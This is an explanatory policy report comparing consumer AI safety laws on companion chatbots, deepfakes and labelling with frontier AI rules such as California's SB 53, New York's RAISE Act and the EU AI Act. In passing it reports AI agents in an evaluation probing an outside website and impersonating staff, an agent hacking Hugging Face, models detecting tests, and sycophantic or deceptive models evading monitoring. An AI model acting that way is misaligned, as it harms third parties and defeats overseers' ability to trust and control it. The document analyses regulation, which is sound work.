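# Consumer AI safety rules and the regulation of frontier AI development and deployment

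## What separates a consumer safety rule from a rule on frontier AI?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) fall roughly into two groups. Consumer rules protect people who use an AI product, or whom its output depicts or deceives, such as a teenager talking to a chatbot or a woman whose face someone has put on a pornographic image. Frontier rules govern how companies develop, test, secure, use and release frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as the latest versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Legislatures have been working on both kinds of rule at once. In October 2025 the law firm ZwillGen described a series of bills in US states, some on frontier models and others on automated decisions, mental health treatment and companion chatbots, which sustain a personal or emotional relationship with the user.

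Consumer safety rules and frontier AI rules differ mostly in when they apply, which is easiest to see by following one imaginary model from start to finish.

### The life of a model

To train a new model, a company first runs a very large body of text, images and sound through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this stage pre-training. In post-training, the developer then refines the model's behaviour, partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Few people outside the company can be harmed at this point unless someone steals the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model.

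A law could still impose requirements at this point. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlined a range of them. The least strict is that the developer notifies the government of a planned training run. A stricter requirement is to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and the strictest is to wait for approval, as the operator of a rocket launch does. The EU already has something like the notification requirement. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of passing a set amount of training computation, or of learning that they have passed it.

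The next stage is testing, in which evaluators check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and red teams, who play the attacker, try to get round its safeguards. The danger doesn't always stay in the laboratory. An incident report from November 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, covers three events during an outside firm's alignment evaluation, a test of how AI agents (models that take actions on a computer by themselves) behave. The agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research institute with no part in the test, and impersonated staff, but they did not reach any private data. A law could require developers to run such tests, let outsiders run some of them, and seal the test environment properly. It could not guarantee accurate results, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues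 warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

If the results satisfy the company, its own staff usually get the model first. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it publicly, and OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). This stage is called internal deployment, and customers, journalists and rivals don't see it. Besides having fewer users, it differs from release because staff may run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and the model may be able to change code and start training runs, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026).

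Delaney and colleagues worry that a rogue employee or model could sabotage the company's own research, that insiders could use the model to prepare an attack, and that the weights could be copied without authorisation. The victims could be anyone, and they would not have known that the model existed. A law could require the developer to report on these risks, restrict access, and not retaliate against employees who raise concerns.

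The company then releases the model, either as a hosted service or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. A host can monitor use, cut off abusers and patch faults. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and they cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. After release, the people at risk include anyone a malicious user might target. A law could require the developer to publish its test results, or it could require a government's permission before release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the second idea as a choice between requiring permission before training, before publication of the weights, or before access through a hosted interface.

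Another company now builds an app on the model, perhaps a companion chatbot with a name and a personality. The app's own users are the most exposed, especially children and people in distress. A law could require the company to disclose that the companion is a machine, check ages, and follow a protocol when a user talks of suicide. Finally, an AI product produces a harmful output, such as a chatbot message encouraging a boy to hurt himself or an image tool's nude picture of his classmate. A specific person then has a complaint, and a law can require the company to take the picture down, report the failure or pay damages.

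Consumer rules mostly deal with the point at which a product harms someone, when the victim can describe what happened. Frontier rules often have to apply earlier, while the victims are still hypothetical and the company holds nearly all the evidence.

### What a law can attach to

A legislature also has to choose what its rule attaches to. There are four main candidates:

- A piece of content. A takedown rule can cover an intimate deepfake whichever model produced it.
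- A use. A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, would have required companies to write impact assessments when they used AI in decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that its wording might have covered an employer who merely advertised a vacancy on social media.
- A model. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the providers of general-purpose models above a certain amount of training computation.
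- A developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves would regulate any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

Consumer rules mostly apply to content and uses, while frontier rules cover models and developers. Statutes often combine these targets. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it and reserves the heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A separate dispute is whether the law should regulate models at all or only their uses.

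### Compute thresholds

Training computation, or compute, is the usual legal test of whether a model counts as frontier. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb for the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, comes out at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also the estimate of Epoch AI.

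Two training-compute thresholds recur in rules on frontier AI. Under its AI Act, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the official wording. The California Legislature chose a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 FLOP, which President Biden had also used in a since-revoked executive order. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, exceeds only the European threshold, while xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, exceeds both.

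Lawmakers are concerned with danger rather than compute itself, but Belfield notes that developers plan a model's compute in advance and often learn what the model can do only after training it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that compute is fairly easy to measure and that a high threshold automatically exempts smaller companies.

Training compute has become a worse proxy for danger, and it errs in both directions. A threshold based on it misses some capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons through a problem before answering and does better the more computation it gets at the time of use. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that its smaller sibling, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although Epoch AI thinks its training compute probably fell below even 10^25 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives illustrative rather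 than measured figures: a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. None of the threshold regimes that Ansari compares attaches any duty to computation at the time of use. Developers can also reduce training compute by training a small model on a large one's answers or by fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes under 1% of the original compute according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

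The threshold covers a growing number of models that are far from the frontier. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. The European Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. Experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, but it had not committed to a change as of April, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The official text of late July still set the threshold at 10^25. The Commission can, however, designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities.

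How to count training compute is also debatable. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to produce synthetic training data, or to carry out a failed run that the developer had to restart. SB 53 settles one such question by including the compute used for later fine-tuning.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists other possible tests, including development cost, benchmark results and the number of commercial users. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to commission a definition based on dangerous capabilities. That would be closer to the actual worry but, as Ball and Ramakrishnan object, it would also give a company a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one would bring it under the law. A compute threshold therefore seems a tolerable way to choose which developers to question, but a poor measure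 of how dangerous their models are.

### The main measures

Lawmakers can choose from a fairly standard set of measures. The first five below are consumer measures, and the other eight are frontier measures.

| Measure | What the company has to do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users that they are dealing with a machine | Use |
| Labels | Mark synthetic images, sound or video | Output |
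| Age checks | Find out whether a user is a minor and adjust the service | Use |
| Self-harm protocol | Respond to signs of suicidal intent and point the user to help | Use |
| Takedown | Remove unlawful content, usually after a complaint | After the output |
| Safety framework | Write down how it assesses severe risks and what it does at a danger threshold | Training onwards |
| Pre-release evaluation | Test for dangerous capabilities or behaviour | Testing |
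| Incident reports | Inform an authority of serious failures by a deadline | Any |
| Third-party audit | Let an outside body check whether it keeps its safety duties | Any |
| Model security | Protect the weights from outsiders, staff and the model itself | Training onwards |
| Whistleblower protection | Refrain from silencing or punishing employees who report a danger | Any |
| Power to block a release | Hold the model back when a government orders it | Before or after release |
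| Limits on development | Keep within a cap on the scale, speed or kind of training | Training |

The last of these is the most drastic, and it is now a mainstream proposal. In September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for pacing frontier models, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

### Four tests of adoption

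Governments and companies announce many more of these measures than they put into force. Four questions help establish whether a government has really adopted one: is it binding, can someone enforce it, does it apply before harm occurs, and does it cover the period before release?

Voluntary commitments fail at the first question because they are not binding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), an advocacy group that wants federal rules, says that each of the three leading developers has since walked back or worked around its own safety commitments. Government pressure can also affect developers without being a rule. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria; if so, developers have no published standard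 to comply with. Even a binding duty can be undemanding. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks but, as Delaney and colleagues observe, sets no minimum standard for their contents.

Enforcement can begin well after a rule takes effect. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not evaluate models, restrict their access to the market or fine their providers until a year later, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Enforcement also depends on capacity, and the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission gained these powers, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

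Whether a rule acts before or after harm is a separate question from whether it acts before or after release. An age check acts before harm, but only once the product is on the market. An incident report about a model in internal use comes after something has gone wrong, though possibly months before release. When a duty applies depends largely on how the statute defines its trigger. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the duty to publish a report on deployment would never arise for a model that stayed inside the company. The California Legislature dealt with internal use through separate duties.

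### Where the line blurs

Sorting rules by stage separates the victims of AI harms better than it separates the causes. One common form of post-training rewards answers that human raters approve of, and Bengio and colleagues note that too much of it can make a model sycophantic or deceptive. A sycophantic companion app might agree with a depressed fourteen-year-old that nothing will get better, while a deceptive agent that maintains a company's servers might report a security check it never ran. The first seems to belong under consumer law and the second under frontier law, but both come from the same training, and the developer would have to correct them there. In July 2026, Stan reported an actual case of misconduct by an agent, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

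Similarly, people can use an image generator to make intimate deepfakes partly because its training data included nude pictures. A developer who removes those pictures from the data can remove much of the ability before anyone is harmed. A consumer rule might never lead to that, because the company behind the app can often comply by putting a filter around the model. The model itself doesn't change, and if its weights are public, the next user can leave the filter out.

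Frontier rules can also fail to cover serious harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. If a trait from training led a thousand teenagers to hurt themselves after separate conversations with a model, that harm would fall outside the definition because it would not come from a single incident.

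## What do the consumer rules require?

Teenagers harmed in that way would have to rely on consumer rules. Many of the newest rules cover chatbots, while others cover sexual deepfakes and labels for synthetic media. Many of these new rules have not taken effect yet.

### Companion chatbots

Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) (SB 243) as the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors. The law has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can keep up a relationship over several interactions. It exempts customer service bots and video game characters but may cover general assistants. *Federal and State Regulators Target AI Chatbots and Intimate Imagery* (2025), by the law firm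 Crowell & Moring, warns that the definition could capture virtual assistants with purposes unrelated to children.

The duties fall on the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public. According to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, every operator needs a protocol against suicide and self-harm content that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must also disclose that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always make that disclosure, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is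 greater. The knowledge requirement weakens the protection of minors, because an operator that never learns its users' ages owes them only the general duties.

New York's companion law, also from 2025, applies regardless of a user's age. According to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* (2026), operators must tell every user that they are talking to a machine, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. They must also have a protocol for suicidal thoughts.

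By June 2026 eleven states had chatbot laws (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026). The newer laws regulate how a chatbot holds its users' attention as well as what it discloses. Washington's HB 2225 restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" towards minors, such as mimicking a romance or asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going (IAPP, *A view from DC*). Oregon's SB 1546 and the California and Washington laws include a private right to sue (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*). Georgia's SB 540 also covers chatbots embedded in other platforms, which earlier proposals did not, according to the start-up advocacy group Engine (*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026). The Oregon and Washington laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026), and WashU Law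 lists an effective date of 1 July 2027 for the Idaho and Nebraska laws.

A smaller group of laws deals with chatbots that act as therapists. Illinois and Nevada prohibit AI from providing mental health care but let licensed therapists use it for paperwork. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI and do not share users' personal information with third parties. Tennessee regulates only how AI is presented to the public. Under its SB 1580, in force since July 2026, developers and deployers may not present an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. The law is less than a page long but lets individuals sue (LexBlog, 2026).

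### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

California's next consumer AI rules nearly came from a ballot measure. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause harm, such as by encouraging self-harm. The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, then proposed a ballot measure called the Kids AI Safety Act, which competed with one from OpenAI. In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have required age checks and banned targeted advertising to children, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

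Other child-safety groups objected. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it limited families' ability to sue and let a company write the rules for harms it was responsible for. The two sponsors halted the campaign, and legislators put the framework into their own bill, SB 1119.

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, in a package of 13 bills on children's safety online. Another bill in the package requires social media companies to drop features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving advice from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported SB 1119, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

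### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a 15-year-old in California tells a companion chatbot in September 2027 that she has been thinking about suicide. Most of Adam's Law will be in force by then.

**Before the conversation.** The operator must have determined her age or given every user the protections for children. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, sets out the default settings for a child's account. The chatbot doesn't carry memories from earlier conversations and sends no push notifications. Each session ends after an hour, and total use is limited to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. If the operator has released a new or substantially modified chatbot since 1 July, it must first have assessed the risks to children in writing and taken reasonable steps to reduce them.

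When a minor mentions suicide to a chatbot, the operator must give them a clear and timely referral to a crisis service. The operator must also have taken reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging suicide, discouraging the minor from talking to an adult or a professional, or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. If the operator determines that the threat is credible and imminent, it must connect the minor directly to 988, the national crisis line, or notify a parent whose account is linked to the minor's, or both. It can notify a parent only if the notice wouldn't put the minor at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the minor that it is doing so. Lecher's report describes the alert to parents as compulsory, but under the statute's wording the connection to 988 is enough during the conversation.

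The operator's choice of how to respond to the conversation affects which evidence survives. If it notified a parent, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. If it offered the helpline instead, it must keep them only once it knows that the user has died or seriously harmed themselves. It must then also notify a parent if practicable. A family that learns of the conversation some other way might find that the operator has already deleted it.

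A child can sue, or a parent can sue for her, if she suffered actual harm because the operator broke the rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, notices or harmful outputs. For emotional harm, she has to show serious distress. The final text (CalMatters, 2026) gives her no right to sue over a missing risk assessment. Public prosecutors can enforce that duty and all the others, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A large company could easily absorb a penalty for one child, but damages for a death, or penalties for a fault that affected thousands of children, would be harder to absorb.

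The duties that apply depend on the date of the conversation. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors but sets no separate date for the deletion. California statutes of this kind normally take effect on the 1 January after enactment, whereas most of the replacement duties start on 1 July. The table shows what the two laws would require on three dates, assuming that the operator knows the girl's age.

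| Duty | December 2026 | February 2027 | September 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer her to a crisis service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tell her that the chatbot is a machine | Yes | Only if she might be misled | Yes, with repeats in long sessions |
| Remind her to take a break | Every three hours | No | Usage reminders and time limits |
| Notify a parent or connect her to a helpline if the threat is imminent | No | No | Yes |

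For six months in 2027, children in California will probably have less protection under these statutes than they have now. This looks like a drafting accident, and the legislature could still correct it.

The same conversation would trigger other duties under an Oregon bill. According to a February description by the law firm Baker Botts (2026), the operator would have to interrupt the conversation rather than merely have a protocol, and report its crisis referrals to the state health authority each year. The bill also covered adults.

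China's internet regulator has proposed even closer supervision. Its December 2025 draft measures on human-like AI services would require a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide, and the provider to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a service for emotional companionship, and users of any age would get a reminder after two hours to pause.

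A British teenager would have had much less legal protection under the law as it stood in late 2025. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes a legal analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and the law firm AWO, which tested UK law on four imaginary cases and found significant gaps in all of them. One case involved a wellbeing assistant that misses the signs of a user's worsening mental health. The rules for medical devices would probably not apply to a product sold as emotional support. Data protection law entitles a user to general information about how a company processes her data, but this won't show her how the assistant behaved in her own case. To win damages, she would often have to prove that the developer fell below a standard of care that nobody has yet defined. Adam's Law addresses parts of this problem by listing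 specific duties and, in some cases, preserving the conversation.

There is hardly any evidence yet on whether chatbot laws protect anyone. Operators' first annual reports to California's Office of Suicide Prevention are not due until July 2027. These reports may be less useful than they could have been because, according to Built In, legislators removed from SB 243 a duty to count how often minors expressed suicidal thoughts and how often an attempt followed. Some child-safety advocates withdrew their support over this and other changes. Adam's Law requires independent audits, but the first audits of existing chatbots are not due until January 2029, and operators with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. That exemption could cover many dedicated companion apps. Meanwhile, families are suing under ordinary liability law. At least seven had sued OpenAI by March 2026 over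 suicides and psychiatric hospital stays that they link to ChatGPT, according to EPIC.

### Sexual deepfakes

The main rule in the United States is the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, including one made with AI. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required covered websites and apps to remove such an image within 48 hours of the victim's request, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against those that don't. Crowell & Moring describe it as the first federal law to limit harmful uses of AI against individuals.

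The 48 hours begin when the victim makes a request, so she must first discover the picture. By then other people may have copied it. The duty also does not cover the tool that made the picture, so the same user can generate another.

Some lawmakers have therefore targeted the services behind the pictures. California's AB 621 makes a company liable if it keeps supporting a deepfake pornography service after receiving notice of what the service does. A web host that ignored a notice would then face liability along with the site's owner. Engine, which represents start-ups, says the law presumes liability and provides for statutory damages, which victims can claim without proving the size of their losses. It expects future bills to extend liability to payment processors, cloud providers and the makers of general image generators, and worries that toolmakers will be held liable for what their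 users do.

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude ones, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The EU added this ban through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July. The ban is only days old, so there is no enforcement to assess yet.

The best available evidence that such services respond to legal pressure comes from the enforcement of older laws. In August 2024 the City of San Francisco sued the operators of more than a dozen of the most-visited sites for making sexual deepfakes, under statutes on deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child sexual abuse material. By October 2025 several of the sites had gone offline or settled, according to Crowell & Moring. We can't tell from the case how many users moved to another site. There seems to be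 no published measure of how quickly platforms comply with the 48-hour rule, or of whether victims see fewer copies.

### Labels on synthetic media

Labelling rules are meant to let people see that a picture or a voice is synthetic, whether or not it harms anyone. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI generators to mark the images, sound, video and text they generate in a form that software can read. Chatbot providers must make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. A company or person who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although the Digital Omnibus gave providers of generators already on the market some extra time to add the machine-readable mark.

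China's labelling measures took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025, and also cover the platforms where people post content. Services that generate content must attach both a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers if they find it. If the metadata is missing but the file shows other signs of AI generation, the platform labels it as suspected synthetic content.

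The Chinese approach has an advantage, because platforms can warn viewers even when a video's maker doesn't want them to. Neither system can do much about someone determined to deceive. A screenshot usually loses the metadata, cropping can remove a visible label, and someone who runs a downloaded model can leave both out. Labels probably work best for the large amount of synthetic media whose makers have no particular reason to hide its origin.

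A California law requires large providers to offer disclosure tools and watermarks. Legislators delayed its start to later in 2026. Washington, Arizona, Illinois and New York have also worked on bills about provenance metadata, which records where a file came from.

### Do any of these rules reach the model?

Most of these duties concern the app rather than the model it runs on. A company can usually comply by adding an on-screen notice, a timer, and a separate program that looks for signs of suicidal intent and displays a hotline number. If the app company didn't train the model, the model's developer may have no duties unless it also offers a chatbot to the public, as OpenAI does.

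The rules on what a chatbot may express are more likely to affect the model's training. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from showing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, or using excessive praise or flattery. Such flattery is a form of sycophancy, which post-training can produce. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. Sycophancy would be hard to filter out because an overly agreeable reply may contain no forbidden words, so a conscientious operator might have to ask for changes in training.

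The legislature weakened this part of the bill. The June draft covered "excessively sycophantic" replies and defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires to increase engagement. The enacted version mentions only praise and flattery. A chatbot that agrees with a depressed boy that his friends don't care about him is not praising him, although other clauses might apply if it then encouraged self-harm. Legislators also dropped a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. Under that duty, compliance would have depended on how dangerous the product was rather than on the operator's procedures.

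Tennessee considered the most direct rule on training. As introduced in December 2025, its SB 1493 would have made it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or homicide. The offence would also have covered training a model to give emotional support in open-ended conversation or to form an emotional relationship with a user, according to PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*. Such a felony carries a sentence of 15 to 60 years, according to Baker Botts. The bill would also have let victims claim $150,000 in damages and let courts order a company to shut down or retrain a model.

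None of this became law. In April 2026 both chambers agreed to amend the bill, and the version the governor signed on 22 May only orders a study by TACIR, a state advisory commission, with a report due by 31 January 2027. FastDemocracy (2026) records the votes and the final summary, and TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) confirms that the bill "would have made it a felony" to train AI in these ways. Engine wrongly described the felony as enacted, and the bill tracker LegiList's *SB 1493* (2026) could mislead readers in the same way because it shows the original summary beside the word "enacted".

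Under the original bill, a prosecutor would have struggled to prove that a developer "knowingly" trained a model to encourage suicide. Developers don't usually train for that. They train models to be agreeable, and the encouragement may be a side effect. The clause on emotional support was too broad, since it could have applied to almost any conversational model.

Texas has a law in force, HB 149, that covers development. It prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a manner intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It also bans developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. These provisions can apply before release, and the attorney general can demand documents after a single complaint. But the provisions depend on intent. Someone who builds a model only to undress people clearly violates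 the law, whereas a company whose general image generator can also do this has many other purposes for it.

Other consumer rules affect development less. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level description of their training data, but it doesn't regulate which data they use. A provider might comply with the EU's marking duty by building a watermark into the generator, but it could instead mark finished files. China's draft rules on human-like services go further and would impose duties on training data, including cleaning it and checking the safety of any synthetic data.

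The closest thing to a safety test before release is the risk assessment in Adam's Law, which California has now enacted. From 1 July 2027, an operator must complete one before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must describe the methods and summarise the results of any evaluation of four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify running no tests of its own. This requirement is sensible because developers can tune a model to do well on a public test.

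From 2029, a consumer rule will require a large operator to get an independent audit before it first releases a companion chatbot. The operator will need another audit before any substantial modification that its own assessment shows to be riskier for children.

The duty is still limited. The auditor examines whether the operator has followed the law's procedures, and doesn't have to certify that the chatbot is safe. No official approves the release or receives the risk assessment beforehand. The attorney general gets a summary of each audit and can request the full report only for cause. A chatbot already on the market on 1 July 2027 needs no assessment until its operator substantially modifies it; an earlier draft would have required one by that date. The listed harms are all to the child using the product, so an operator could complete the assessment without asking whether the underlying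 model can help with a cyberattack. The law also exempts chatbots that a company offers only to its own staff, so a developer can use a new model internally for months without having to assess anything under the law.

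## What do California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers?

Some state laws apply to the developer of the underlying model, whether or not that developer runs an app. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted laws closely modelled on it, both taking effect on 1 January 2027, and Connecticut has adopted one part of it. These laws deal with catastrophic risk rather than harm to individual users, and none sets a level of safety that a model must reach.

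### California's SB 53

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP includes computation a developer intends to use, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the statute, so a company can become a frontier developer at the start of a training run. A "large frontier developer", which has heavier duties, is one that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue is included, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company counts as large.

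For harm above the law's thresholds (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage) to count as catastrophic, the model must do at least one of three things in a single incident:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
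- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition would probably not cover an attack in which a criminal gang used a model to shut down a power grid but directed it at every step, because a person would be supervising the model. It also excludes risks from information that is available in much the same form elsewhere and from lawful activity by the federal government.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics. These include the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards for a model that might cross one, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. Because the framework only has to describe the developer's approach, a developer that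 rarely uses outside assessors could probably satisfy that item by explaining when it uses them.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Nobody outside the company has to see the report before the release. A smaller developer's report is a short list of facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

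The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
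- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last of these can arise before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the state until somebody was hurt. That seems a serious weakness in a law about catastrophes, since the information would be most useful to the state before the thief used the model.

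SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

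However, the whistleblower protection applies only to "covered employees", the few people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who reported a dangerous but lawful practice would not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a violation of the law. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. The AI law also doesn't protect reports made to journalists.

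Only the Attorney General can seek the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and far less for the biggest companies. The penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of the act with text from California's law. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315,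 the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026.

The three laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. The table lists the main differences.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |
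| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
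| Disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

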